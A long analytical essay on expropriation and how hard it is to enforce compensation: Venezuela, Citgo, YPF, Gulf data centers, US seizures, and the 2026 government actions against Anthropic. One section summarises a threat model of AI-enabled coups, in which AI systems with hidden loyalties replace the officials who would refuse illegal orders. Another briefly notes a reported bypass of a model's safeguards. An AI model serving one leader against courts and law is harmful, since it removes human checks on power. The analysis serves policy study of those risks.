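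ConocoPhillips brought its contract claim against PDVSA to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose tribunal awarded it about $2 billion in April 2018. ConocoPhillips immediately went to court to enforce the award in the Dutch Caribbean, where PDVSA stored oil and loaded it for export. By 20 August ConocoPhillips had announced a settlement. According to Shale Experts, an industry website, PDVSA would pay about $500 million within 90 days and the rest over four and a half years, and ConocoPhillips would suspend its enforcement actions. PDVSA paid a total of between $750 million and $800 million before it defaulted in 2019.

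ConocoPhillips collected more in a few months by interfering with PDVSA's exports than it had in the previous decade. But once ConocoPhillips suspended its court actions, it depended on PDVSA being able and willing to keep paying.

### The sale of Citgo's parent

Citgo, the fifth-largest oil refiner in the United States, is Venezuela's most valuable property within reach of a foreign court. PDVSA owns it through a chain of Delaware companies. *Crystallex International Corp. v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2025), an opinion of the US District Court for the District of Delaware, describes how creditors reached it.

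Venezuela nationalized its gold mines in 2011 and took a site that the Canadian company Crystallex had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing. Crystallex won an arbitration award of $1.2 billion plus interest under a treaty between Canada and Venezuela. It turned the award into an American judgment and in 2017 asked a federal court in Delaware for the shares of Citgo's parent company, PDV Holding, which belonged to Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA. The judge ruled in 2018 that PDVSA was Venezuela's alter ego, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Members of the president's cabinet had usually run PDVSA, and the state made it fund government programs and sell oil to allies below the market price.

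Other creditors then brought at least 30 similar actions. The creditors the judge admitted to the sale claim more than $20 billion, and he ranked them by the date each had asked for the shares. ConocoPhillips' main contract claim, now $1.4 billion, came third, and its ICSID claim, now $11.5 billion with interest, came fourteenth.

In November 2025 the judge approved a bid of $5.9 billion from Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. On the court's figures, this price almost exactly covers the claims in the first nine places on the list. ConocoPhillips would collect its contract claims in full and nothing on the ICSID award.

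The sale has not closed, because American sanctions forbid it without a license from the US Treasury. *General License No. 52C*, issued by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, allows American companies to do much business with PDVSA but expressly excludes enforcing judgments and arbitral awards against it. The Delaware judge conceded that doubts about the license may have reduced the number of bidders and the price.

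The Treasury has also repeatedly stopped a group of PDVSA's bondholders from enforcing their claim to 50.1% of Citgo's holding company. Its latest postponement lasts until 18 December 2026 (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*). The editor José Enrique Arrioja argues in AS/COA's *José Enrique Arrioja to Fortune regarding Control of Venezuelan Subsidiary Citgo Petroleum* that protecting Citgo from sale gives Washington "big leverage" over Venezuela. The Delaware court controls the shares, but the US government decides whether creditors are paid, and it has other uses for Citgo.

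The dispute over the sale of Citgo continued after the United States captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Argus Media's *US Citgo sale hangs in the balance* (2026) reports that lawyers for Venezuela and PDVSA asked an appeals court that month to cancel the sale, calling the price "grossly inadequate". At a hearing in October, the judges appeared skeptical of the argument that an appearance of bias had tainted the sale, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. CiudadCCS's *Pdvsa prevé nombrar nuevas juntas directivas para sus filiales en EEUU* reports that PDVSA's lawyer told the same court the company was preparing to appoint new boards for its American subsidiaries.

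The mining company Gold Reserve, which lost the auction, has since asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding. *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, 2026) reports that the company cites Citgo's recovery and a bid of $12.13 billion. Gold Reserve is also tenth on the list of creditors, just below the point where Amber's money runs out. If the whole $12.13 billion went to the listed creditors, roughly $3.5 billion might reach ConocoPhillips' ICSID claim. However, the judge found in 2025 that the shares were worth less than $10 billion.

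### Argentina and YPF

Argentina privatized its oil company, YPF, in 1993 and tried to reassure investors that a later government would not simply take it back. *Petersen Energía Inversora v. Argentine Republic* (2026), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes the arrangement. YPF's bylaws required the state to offer to buy out the other shareholders at an above-market price if it ever regained control. Shares it acquired without making this offer would carry no votes. YPF repeated the promise in the prospectus for its New York share sale.

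On 16 April 2012 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take 51% of YPF from the Spanish oil company Repsol, and an official took over the powers of the board. The state never made the offer to other shareholders that YPF's bylaws required. Axel Kicillof, the deputy economy minister, told the Senate that the requirement was a "bear trap" and that respecting the bylaws would be "stupid". In June some shareholders objected that the state could not vote its new shares, but it voted them.

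Repsol sued in several countries and then settled for $5 billion, which Argentina paid in government bonds. Repsol transferred title in May 2014.

The next largest shareholder, Petersen, could not wait that long. It had borrowed to buy its 25% and relied on YPF's dividends to pay the interest. When the dividends stopped, its lenders foreclosed on the shares within weeks. Petersen's liquidators later sold its legal claim to a subsidiary of Burford Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, for €15 million and 30% of any winnings. Data center owners also borrow heavily, so a seizure could ruin them long before any tribunal ruled.

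Petersen and Eton Park, a New York hedge fund, sued Argentina in New York for failing to make the offer. Argentina claimed immunity, but the Second Circuit let the case proceed in 2018 because it concerned a commercial activity, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *$16 billion judgment against Argentina reversed* explains. In 2023 trial judge Loretta Preska awarded the two shareholders $16.1 billion, about 45% of Argentina's budget for 2024. She later ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares towards the debt.

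The Second Circuit reversed the judgment 2–1 on 27 March 2026 and cancelled the order about the shares. WilmerHale (2026), a law firm, identifies two independent grounds, both in Argentine law. The bylaws created no obligations between shareholders that could support the claim. Even if they had, Argentina's expropriation law ruled out the damages.

MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026) reports that in June the full appeals court declined to rehear the case, and that Preska formally closed it in October. Burford has also begun ICSID proceedings. Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026) reports that the shareholders petitioned the US Supreme Court on 30 September, the last possible day. Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December, according to Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise el* (2026). The Supreme Court usually takes about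 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each term.

This case raises a problem for Bostrom's proposal to make expropriation costly with legal devices that multinational companies already use. YPF had a clause written for this event, with a price formula, and had published it to investors. But the clause was subject to Argentine law, and the Second Circuit held that this law let Argentina take control without paying damages for breaching the clause. An AGI company's charter would need to be enforceable under another state's law, and that state's courts would need to be able to reach the seizing party's property.

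### Who gets paid

| Claimant | Awarded or agreed | Collected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConocoPhillips against Venezuela | $8.5 billion plus interest | Little or nothing | Final award, but fourteenth in line for Citgo |
| ConocoPhillips against PDVSA | About $2 billion | $750–800 million | Third in line, waiting for the sale |
| Crystallex against Venezuela | $1.2 billion plus interest | Part, under an earlier settlement | First in line, with about $1 billion outstanding |
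| Repsol against Argentina | $5 billion | All of it, in bonds | Settled in 2014 |
| Petersen and Eton Park against Argentina | $16.1 billion, reversed on appeal | Nothing | Supreme Court petition and ICSID proceedings pending |

The Venezuelan cases suggest that owners tend to be paid when a friendly court has custody of something the expropriating state values. PDVSA settled once courts could block its exports. Citgo's creditors have a reasonable chance of payment only because its refineries are in Louisiana, Texas and Illinois. The argument that whoever has custody prevails works in the owner's favor here, because the host state controls the oil field but another country controls the refineries.

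Custody by a friendly court is not enough to secure recovery, though. American judges have held the Citgo shares on behalf of creditors for years without completing a sale. In the YPF case, an appeals court overruled a sympathetic trial judge because it read Argentine law differently.

Owners can be compensated without a foreign court seizing the state's assets. Argentina paid Repsol $5 billion in a settlement over YPF, although no foreign court had seized anything valuable on Repsol's behalf. YPF owned some of the world's largest shale deposits and needed foreign partners to develop them, but potential partners were reluctant to join while Repsol was threatening to sue them. Ecuador agreed in 2017 to pay ConocoPhillips $337 million for expropriated oil interests, and it paid without a court having to sell its property. Mexico nationalized its oil industry in 1938 and agreed four years later,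 while it was repairing relations with the United States, to pay the American companies about $24 million, far less than they wanted.

All three governments wanted something that foreign investors or governments could withhold, such as credit, technology or trade. Venezuela may now be moving in the same direction. ConocoPhillips' chief executive, Ryan Lance, has put recovering about $10 billion in awards ahead of new drilling there, according to Bloomberg Government's *ConocoPhillips Wants Venezuelan Payback Before Drilling for Oil* (2026). A state generally pays when someone outside its control can withhold something it needs, whether through a court or by other means. Payment is therefore least likely from a government that has already isolated itself or can do without new investment.

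### Foreign-owned data centers in the Gulf

American companies planning data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are at the first stage of Vernon's bargain, when the host is still competing for them. Hajjaji (2025), in *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers*, writes that most of these projects rely on long-term rights to use land that someone else owns. Investors need to register these rights properly and make sure the rights are transferable, particularly if lenders are to accept them as security.

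The company that owns the data center is often in a free zone such as the Abu Dhabi Global Market, where foreigners may own all of it. These zones have their own courts and apply English common law, so investors often choose them for arbitration as well. State investment funds are often partners and may require the right to approve important decisions. Hajjaji advises investors to consider waivers of sovereign immunity. Such a waiver should cover seizure of the fund's property as well as lawsuits, since otherwise an investor who wins an award against the fund may be unable to collect it.

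These arrangements help in a commercial dispute with a government that still respects its own institutions. In an outright seizure they have the same weakness as YPF's bylaws, because a free zone's courts exist under the host state's law. Seating the arbitration in London or Singapore would at least prevent the host's judges from setting the award aside.

American owners need to plan separately for treaty protection, because the United States had no investment treaty with either country when President Trump announced the 2025 chip deals. An American company could invest through a British subsidiary, as ConocoPhillips did through Dutch ones, because Britain has had an investment treaty with the UAE since the early 1990s. It would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable, since tribunals have rejected claims from investors who restructured too late.

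Export controls may work against this plan. Hajjaji notes that companies may buy chips through a US parent company to keep control over compliance. If the parent also owns the chips, the most valuable part of the data center belongs to a company without treaty protection, and the British subsidiary can claim only for the buildings and its right to use the hardware.

An owner with a valid award would have far better prospects against the Gulf states than against Venezuela. The Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds hold enormous investments in the United States and Europe, and the states want to remain welcome there as investors. The owner would still have to prove that a fund was the state's alter ego or had waived its immunity. The American government could also block enforcement to protect an ally, as its treatment of Citgo shows.

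### When money is not an adequate remedy

In the earlier payoff example, the state gained only the plant's profits. Suppose the plant is instead a data center running an AI system that the government considers worth another $50 billion for its military or its hold on power. Seizing it is then worth $60 billion to the state. Even if the state is certain to pay the owner $10 billion and suffers the other $6 billion in costs, it has a net gain of $44 billion.

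Tribunals generally base compensation on what the investor lost, not on what the state gained. If a government takes a business worth $10 billion and gains a decisive advantage over its rivals, the owner's damages would usually reflect only the $10 billion. Those rivals may be harmed most, but they have no claim unless they also invested.

Enforcement would also be harder. Russia made Sri Lanka give up the Aeroflot jet in four days, and a government that had gained a large military or economic lead from a seized data center could put much more pressure on any country whose courts tried to make it pay.

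## When the home government is the seizing party

When Argentina took over YPF, Repsol could sue in several countries. An American company whose own government seized its data center would have much less outside help. It could not use an investment treaty, since those cover only foreign investors, and it could not rely on its government to press the claim abroad, since that government would be the defendant. Foreign shareholders would do little better, because of the eight smaller founders in MacAskill's project, only South Korea has a treaty that lets its investors take the United States to arbitration.

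The owner could still sue in the domestic courts. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in 1931 that this protects foreign owners too. A judge can also order the government to return the asset. But the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which is part of the same government that would have to obey.

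### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and operate most of the country's steel mills. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the order relied on no specific statute, only on the president's general powers under the Constitution and the laws.

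The seizure changed little at the mills. Sawyer told the presidents of the steel companies to serve as operating managers for the United States, and they kept running their plants under protest, without soldiers moving in. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to end the seizure, but an appeals court suspended the order. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three, and Truman returned the mills the same day. The union then struck for more than seven weeks.

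Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing the government to seize plants in labor disputes, but left that power out of the Taft-Hartley Act. Other statutes allowed the government to take property, but its lawyers called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome". Louis Fisher's encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure. The other four justices in the majority gave more weight to what Congress had already decided. The ruling therefore offers much less protection against a seizure that Congress has approved.

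Youngstown provides little evidence about whether a court can defeat a government that has physical custody, because Truman never had physical custody of the steel mills. If he had defied the Court, the managers, who also opposed the seizure, could have stopped following Commerce Secretary Sawyer's instructions. Truman would then have needed troops and substitute managers at dozens of plants.

Obeying the ruling was hard for Truman but bearable. He believed a strike would endanger the troops in Korea. But he could have sought an 80-day injunction against the strike under the Taft-Hartley Act, and he could still ask Congress for new powers. He had also announced that he would not run again. Returning the mills led to a summer of lost steel production, but it did not permanently shift power to anyone else. A president who thought a data center was about to produce a decisive military advantage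 would have far more to lose by obeying.

An earlier seizure went differently. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office because he refused to hand over the business. That December President Roosevelt seized more of the company's stores and warehouses, and the Army ran them. In January 1945 a district judge ruled this second seizure unlawful but let the Army stay during the appeal. The appeals court sided with the government, and the Army left only after the war ended. Roosevelt had a wartime statute to rely on, which Truman lacked, so the Army's custody of the stores does not explain the whole difference. But because it had custody, the Army kept running them even after Montgomery Ward won in the lower court.

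Owners in such cases can at least be paid. The government formally seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine in 1943, while its managers stayed in place. In 1951 the Supreme Court awarded the company about $2,200 for losses from a wage increase the government had ordered.

### Powers short of nationalization

A president today has several ways to direct an AI company without taking ownership of it.

| Power | What it allows | Main limits |
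|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Making companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' | The order must serve national defense, and the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Freezing property, and blocking transactions, in which a foreign country or national has an interest | The president must declare an emergency whose source is largely abroad, and the owner normally keeps title |
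| Export controls | Requiring a license before foreigners receive specified goods, software or technology, even inside the United States | They can stop a company from serving foreigners but cannot make it serve the government |
| Procurement rules | Refusing to buy from a company, or excluding it from sensitive government systems | They cover the government's own purchases and its contractors' work on them |

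The Defense Production Act comes closest to forced service, but it is unclear whether the government could use it to remove a developer's restrictions on how customers use a model. Under the regulations, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that a ban on certain uses is one of its regular terms. The government could answer that the phrase covers prices and payment, not what the military does with its purchase. The government's position would be weaker if it demanded a model retrained to behave differently, because the developer could say it does not supply such a product.

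Emergency economic powers are a problem for Bostrom's plan, which relies on foreign shareholders to deter expropriation. These powers cover property in which foreigners have an interest, including their shares. After declaring an emergency, the president could freeze shares held by selected countries or funds, which would stop their votes and dividends without touching the company's data centers. Congress can end an emergency, but overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses.

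### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used two of these powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and threatened to use a third. American intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. After delivery, Anthropic could not alter the model, shut it down, or see what the Pentagon asked it to do.

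The Pentagon could therefore have ignored both prohibitions without the company finding out. Instead it spent months trying to get Anthropic to drop them. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow "all lawful uses". He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

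The negotiations are evidence against premise 1, that a rule binds a party only if someone can enforce it against that party. The Pentagon probably negotiated for practical reasons. Military lawyers and contractors would have applied the written terms, and every new version of Claude is a separate model that only Anthropic can train and deliver.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using its technology, and Hegseth added that no military contractor could do business with the company. Several agencies cut off access within hours. The Pentagon was to have up to six months to switch, during which Anthropic had to keep supplying it.

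In early March Hegseth issued formal designations under two statutes, section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier to sabotage or subvert them. It does not cover other agencies or contractors' unrelated business.

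On 26 March Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the president's and Hegseth's announcements and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay, and it complied for more than five months. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded its powers under section 3252. But she rejected the claim based on *Youngstown* because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a product.

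The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the second designation, made under the 2018 act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges refused to suspend it in April, saying that they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. A week after Lin's August ruling, a senior Pentagon official announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The official was not necessarily defying the ruling, because the second designation remained in force.

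The appeals court upheld the supply chain risk label by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing military work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

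Anthropic thus won against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. The government could easily obey Lin's order, because it left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers and OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break in February. The government also did not want to lose Anthropic's technology entirely. In April the company was discussing its new Mythos model with the White House, and the National Security Agency was already deploying it, according to news reports cited by the court.

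The case also creates a problem for technical safeguards. A Pentagon official first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. The government abandoned this argument after Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do so. A supplier with a kill switch would be easier to exclude, since section 3252 concerns adversaries who could "deny" or "disrupt" a system. Foreign governments holding such a switch, as MacAskill proposes, would fit that description better than an American company does.

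### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used export controls in June, this time against models already on the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive received on 12 June required the company to suspend access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

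The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. The company complied, but replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive could reach users inside the United States because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. The White House had no power designed for stopping a model's release, and the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that an executive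 order signed earlier that month contained no mechanism for doing so. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. Anthropic had relied on those rules for part of its case before Lin.

The suspension ended after 18 days. In a 30 June letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export the models. The company had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

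The government used an export order to change how Anthropic ran its most valuable product, without sending anyone to a data center. Physical custody mattered only indirectly, because American police and courts can reach Anthropic's staff and offices. The order gave the government no new access to the models, since an export order cannot make a developer hand over its weights or work for the state.

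Allied governments had no say, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch and the European Commission had recently obtained access to Anthropic's latest models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the problem because it stopped allies from using the models for cyber defense. MacAskill's smaller founders could lose access in the same way, even if they kept all their shares and votes.

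Such an order is also cheaper for the government than a seizure. American courts rarely treat a temporary restriction on the use of property as a taking, so the owner would probably have no claim to compensation. If the government seized the servers instead, it would owe at least their rental value.

### Whether AI could replace the people who refuse

An order from a court or a president takes effect only if people carry it out. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove much of this dependence. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders limits what a leader can do. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them and make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers,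 and its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. A partly automated army could be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

If Truman had had such systems, he could have dismissed the steel executives as soon as they stopped cooperating. A president who seized a data center could likewise ignore a judge without worrying that the guards or administrators would side with the court.

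But most of the people the president would need do not work for him. A data center depends on a power company, network operators, banks and equipment suppliers. Automation would not by itself make any of them obey him. If a Texas utility replaced its control room staff with AI, the software would presumably follow the utility's instructions, and the utility's directors could still decide to respect a court order. The president would need all of these systems to obey him, either through hidden loyalties built in by a common developer or through legal pressure on each company. Judges can also fine or jail officials for contempt, which gives subordinates a personal reason to obey the court.

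Automation still weakens this protection, because it reduces the number of people who can refuse. Suppose holding a data center against a court order requires 20 people in key posts, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the other five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The real figure could be higher, since a leader would try to keep the five most loyal people, or lower, since one refusal often encourages others.

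This change will reach some jobs before others. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. AI has since come much closer to that level in software work than in physical work. A government may therefore be able to automate network administration and the drafting of orders well before it can do without guards and electricians. Some orders already take very few people to carry out. In February 2026 the government's personnel office cut off its staff's access to Claude the same day the president posted his instruction. Federal agencies later obeyed Lin's injunction too, but they gave up little by doing so. Their compliance is weak evidence that they would obey a court when a president's hold on power was at stake.

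Competition can make a supplier's refusal ineffective even without automation. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but this did not stop OpenAI from supplying the Pentagon. A refusal is more effective when every capable supplier joins it, or when the government cannot wait for a replacement.

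Davidson and his co-authors want to build some of this refusal into AI itself. They recommend that developers train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. They also favor technically enforced terms of service, because a leader cannot remove them alone. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had no such enforcement. If Anthropic's appeal fails, the government may be able to exclude a developer for fear that it will build its own limits into a model, and then buy from one that won't.

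## Whether the seizing party can run what it took

Staff who refuse to work for a seizing party can stop it only until it finds replacements. Britain expected Iran to fail without British oilmen in 1951, and Egypt to fail without foreign pilots at the Suez Canal in 1956. Iran's oil exports almost stopped for three years, while ships kept moving through the canal. Both countries lost most of their foreign experts, so the difference in outcomes must be partly due to what each asset needed besides experts.

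### Abadan, 1951

In spring 1951, Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (later BP). Its refinery at Abadan was the world's largest and could process 500,000 barrels a day, according to Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951). The company employed about 4,300 foreigners in 1949. Iranians held only 18 of the 210 posts in its highest staff grade, according to *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me* (Jefroudi, 2017). The CIA's *Current Outlook in Iran* (1951) called any attempt to run the industry without British aid "certain to end in disillusionment".

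Iran's crude output fell 96%, from about 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 27,000 in 1952 and 1953, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Industry ii. Iran’s Oil and Gas Resources*. Most of the fall came before the last British employees left in October 1951. Papers Past's *Oilfields in Kuwait*, a news report from August 1951, gives Iran's output as 2.5 million tons in June and 470,000 in July. Tankers had stopped collecting the oil by July, and the refinery had to close once the storage tanks filled up.

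Iranians moved into the vacant posts. Time reported that the government announced that autumn that it had restarted part of the refinery without foreign engineers. The refinery now supplied mainly Iran. Torkild Rieber, an American oilman who advised the World Bank, estimated that Abadan could have made 21,000 tons of refined products instead of 3,000 if it had had buyers. These were probably daily figures, since 3,000 tons is slightly less than Iran's daily crude output at the time. If so, the remaining staff and equipment could have run the refinery at about 30% of its old capacity, but the lack of buyers kept it below 5%.

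Experts from eight oil companies, including Anglo-Iranian, toured the oil fields in February 1954. They found the industry unexpectedly well kept, apart from its transport, but short of supervisors and spare parts. Rieber thought 425 to 500 foreign technicians could restore full operation. His estimate was about right, since in 1957, after foreign companies had returned, Iran produced more oil than in 1950 with only 510 foreign staff. The industry needed foreign experts, but only about an eighth as many as it had employed before.

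Iran had much more trouble finding tankers and buyers. The major oil companies controlled most of the world's tankers and raised their output elsewhere, as *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) explains. Kuwait's production reached a record 2.7 million tons in July 1951, 50% more than its monthly average earlier that year. Time reported that Anglo-Iranian's chairman soon announced the company had replaced two thirds of its lost oil.

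Britain also treated the oil as stolen property, and advertised the claim in 33 newspapers in 20 countries. In July 1952 the Royal Navy seized the Italian tanker *Rose Mary*, which was carrying 1,000 tons. The largest shipment to get past the blockade, aboard a Japanese tanker in April 1953, was 18,000 tons, about five hours of Iran's production before the crisis. Anglo-Iranian's title was more useful than the aircraft lessors' title in Russia because Iran had to ship the oil by sea to make money from it, and Britain had warships along the route.

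The blockade had not yet forced Iran to give in. American intelligence analysts expected Iran to pay for essential imports through 1953 even without oil revenue, according to the State Department's *Probable Developments in Iran Through 1953*. Farming made up most of the economy, and the harvests were good. The government kept the oil workers on its payroll and covered its deficit partly by printing money. American and British intelligence services then helped overthrow Prime Minister Mohammed Mossadegh in August 1953, so nobody knows how long Iran could have held out.

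### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Most of the pilots who guided ships through the canal were foreign, and at midnight on 14 September, 93 of them walked off the job. Time's *Nasser Reacts* reports that 65 stayed, only 33 of whom had Suez experience. Egypt complained to the United Nations that Britain, France and officials of the old company had incited the pilots to leave.

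The first full convoy under Egyptian pilots, 13 ships, left Port Said at 2:30 that morning. According to Time's *Under New Management*, 2,432 ships had used the canal since the seizure, 301 of them in roughly the first week after the walkout. That works out at about 43 ships a day before the pilots left, slightly above the 1955 average of about 40. Afterwards the rate probably fell a little, but Egypt soon restored the normal three convoys a day. Some owners had sent their ships round the Cape of Good Hope, and a newsreel script kept by Learning on Screen mentions "reduced traffic", so Egypt did not face the full workload at first.

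Egypt replaced the pilots quickly, partly because piloting is a widespread profession. A harbor or river pilot already knows how to handle a large ship and has to learn only one canal, about a hundred miles long. Time reported that Egypt had sent two recruiters to West Germany before the walkout to look for candidates on the Kiel Canal and other waterways. *Canal Zone* (British Movietone News, 1956) shows that the first Soviet recruits arrived within days of the walkout. Moscow could easily embarrass Britain and France by lending a few pilots.

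Egypt also accepted more risk. Only seven of the available pilots, three Egyptians and four Greeks, met the old company's standard for the biggest ships. The others had to work beyond their previous rating, and everyone worked longer hours. There was no serious accident in the first weeks. This was probably partly luck, but it also suggests that the old company had more pilots, or stricter rules, than it needed.

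Ships kept using the Suez Canal after Egypt seized it, because avoiding it meant a detour of thousands of miles. British and French shipowners mostly paid their tolls to the old company abroad, but Egypt let their ships through anyway, giving up revenue for a while to prove that it could run the canal.

By mid-October the canal was running so smoothly that Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had lost his clearest reason for war, according to *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)*. Britain, France and Israel attacked two weeks later. Egypt then sank ships in the canal to block it, and it stayed closed until the following spring. In Parliament in 1958, the Labour MP Emrys Hughes asked why more ships were using the canal than when the British pilots worked there (Hansard (1958)).

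### Iran's F-14 fighters after 1979

Iran did not need foreign customers to use its F-14 Tomcat fighters, but only the United States made them and no third country flew them. The Shah had ordered 80, along with their long-range Phoenix missiles, and 79 had arrived before the 1979 revolution. The American contractors who helped maintain them went home. Washington cut off parts after militants took US embassy staff hostage that November.

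Iran still had American-trained air crews and mechanics and a large stock of spares. It urgently needed to keep the jets flying after Iraq invaded in September 1980. The air force brought back some of the officers the new regime had purged or jailed. Mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others.

Estimates of how many F-14s Iran could fly during its war with Iraq conflict sharply. American officials put the number at 15 to 20 in 1984, yet Iran flew 25 over Tehran in a parade in February 1985. The aviation writers Tom Cooper and Farzad Bishop, who interviewed Iranian crews, describe the fleet as much more active than most Western analysts believed at the time. Both sides had reasons to mislead. The count also depends on what qualifies as operational. An aircraft can join a parade without a working radar or missiles, so the parade count is only an upper limit on the number available for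 combat that day.

Iran bought more parts on the black market. In 1985 American authorities broke up a ring that had stolen F-14 parts from the US Navy's stores. After the navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon's surplus sales became another source. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that customs agents had confiscated F-14 parts from middlemen working for Iran and returned them to the Pentagon, which sold them again, with the evidence tags still attached, to a suspected Iranian broker. Congress banned such sales in 2008, and contractors shredded most of the retired American aircraft.

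Iranian factories gradually took over much of the work. They overhauled engines, made simpler parts and replaced some of the old electronics. The Phoenix missiles were harder to sustain, since Iran could not buy new ones. Its engineers first adapted a ground-launched American missile, the Hawk, for the F-14, and later built the Fakour-90, which closely resembles the Phoenix. Iran has announced many such achievements without showing how well the products work in combat.

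Published estimates of how many F-14s Iran could fly in the 2020s ranged from about ten to about forty. In June 2025 Israel released footage of its strikes on F-14s parked at Iranian airfields, though some may already have been unflyable. Iranian fighters did little to hinder the Israeli air force in that campaign. Iran had kept its F-14s in use for more than 40 years, but by then its opponents were flying far newer aircraft.

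The embargo therefore reduced Iran's use of the F-14s without ending it, even though the United States was the only supplier. Fighter parts are small enough to smuggle, and a mechanic can take a part from one aircraft to fix another. Iran had no similar way to replace a missing fleet of oil tankers.

### Nexperia, 2025–26

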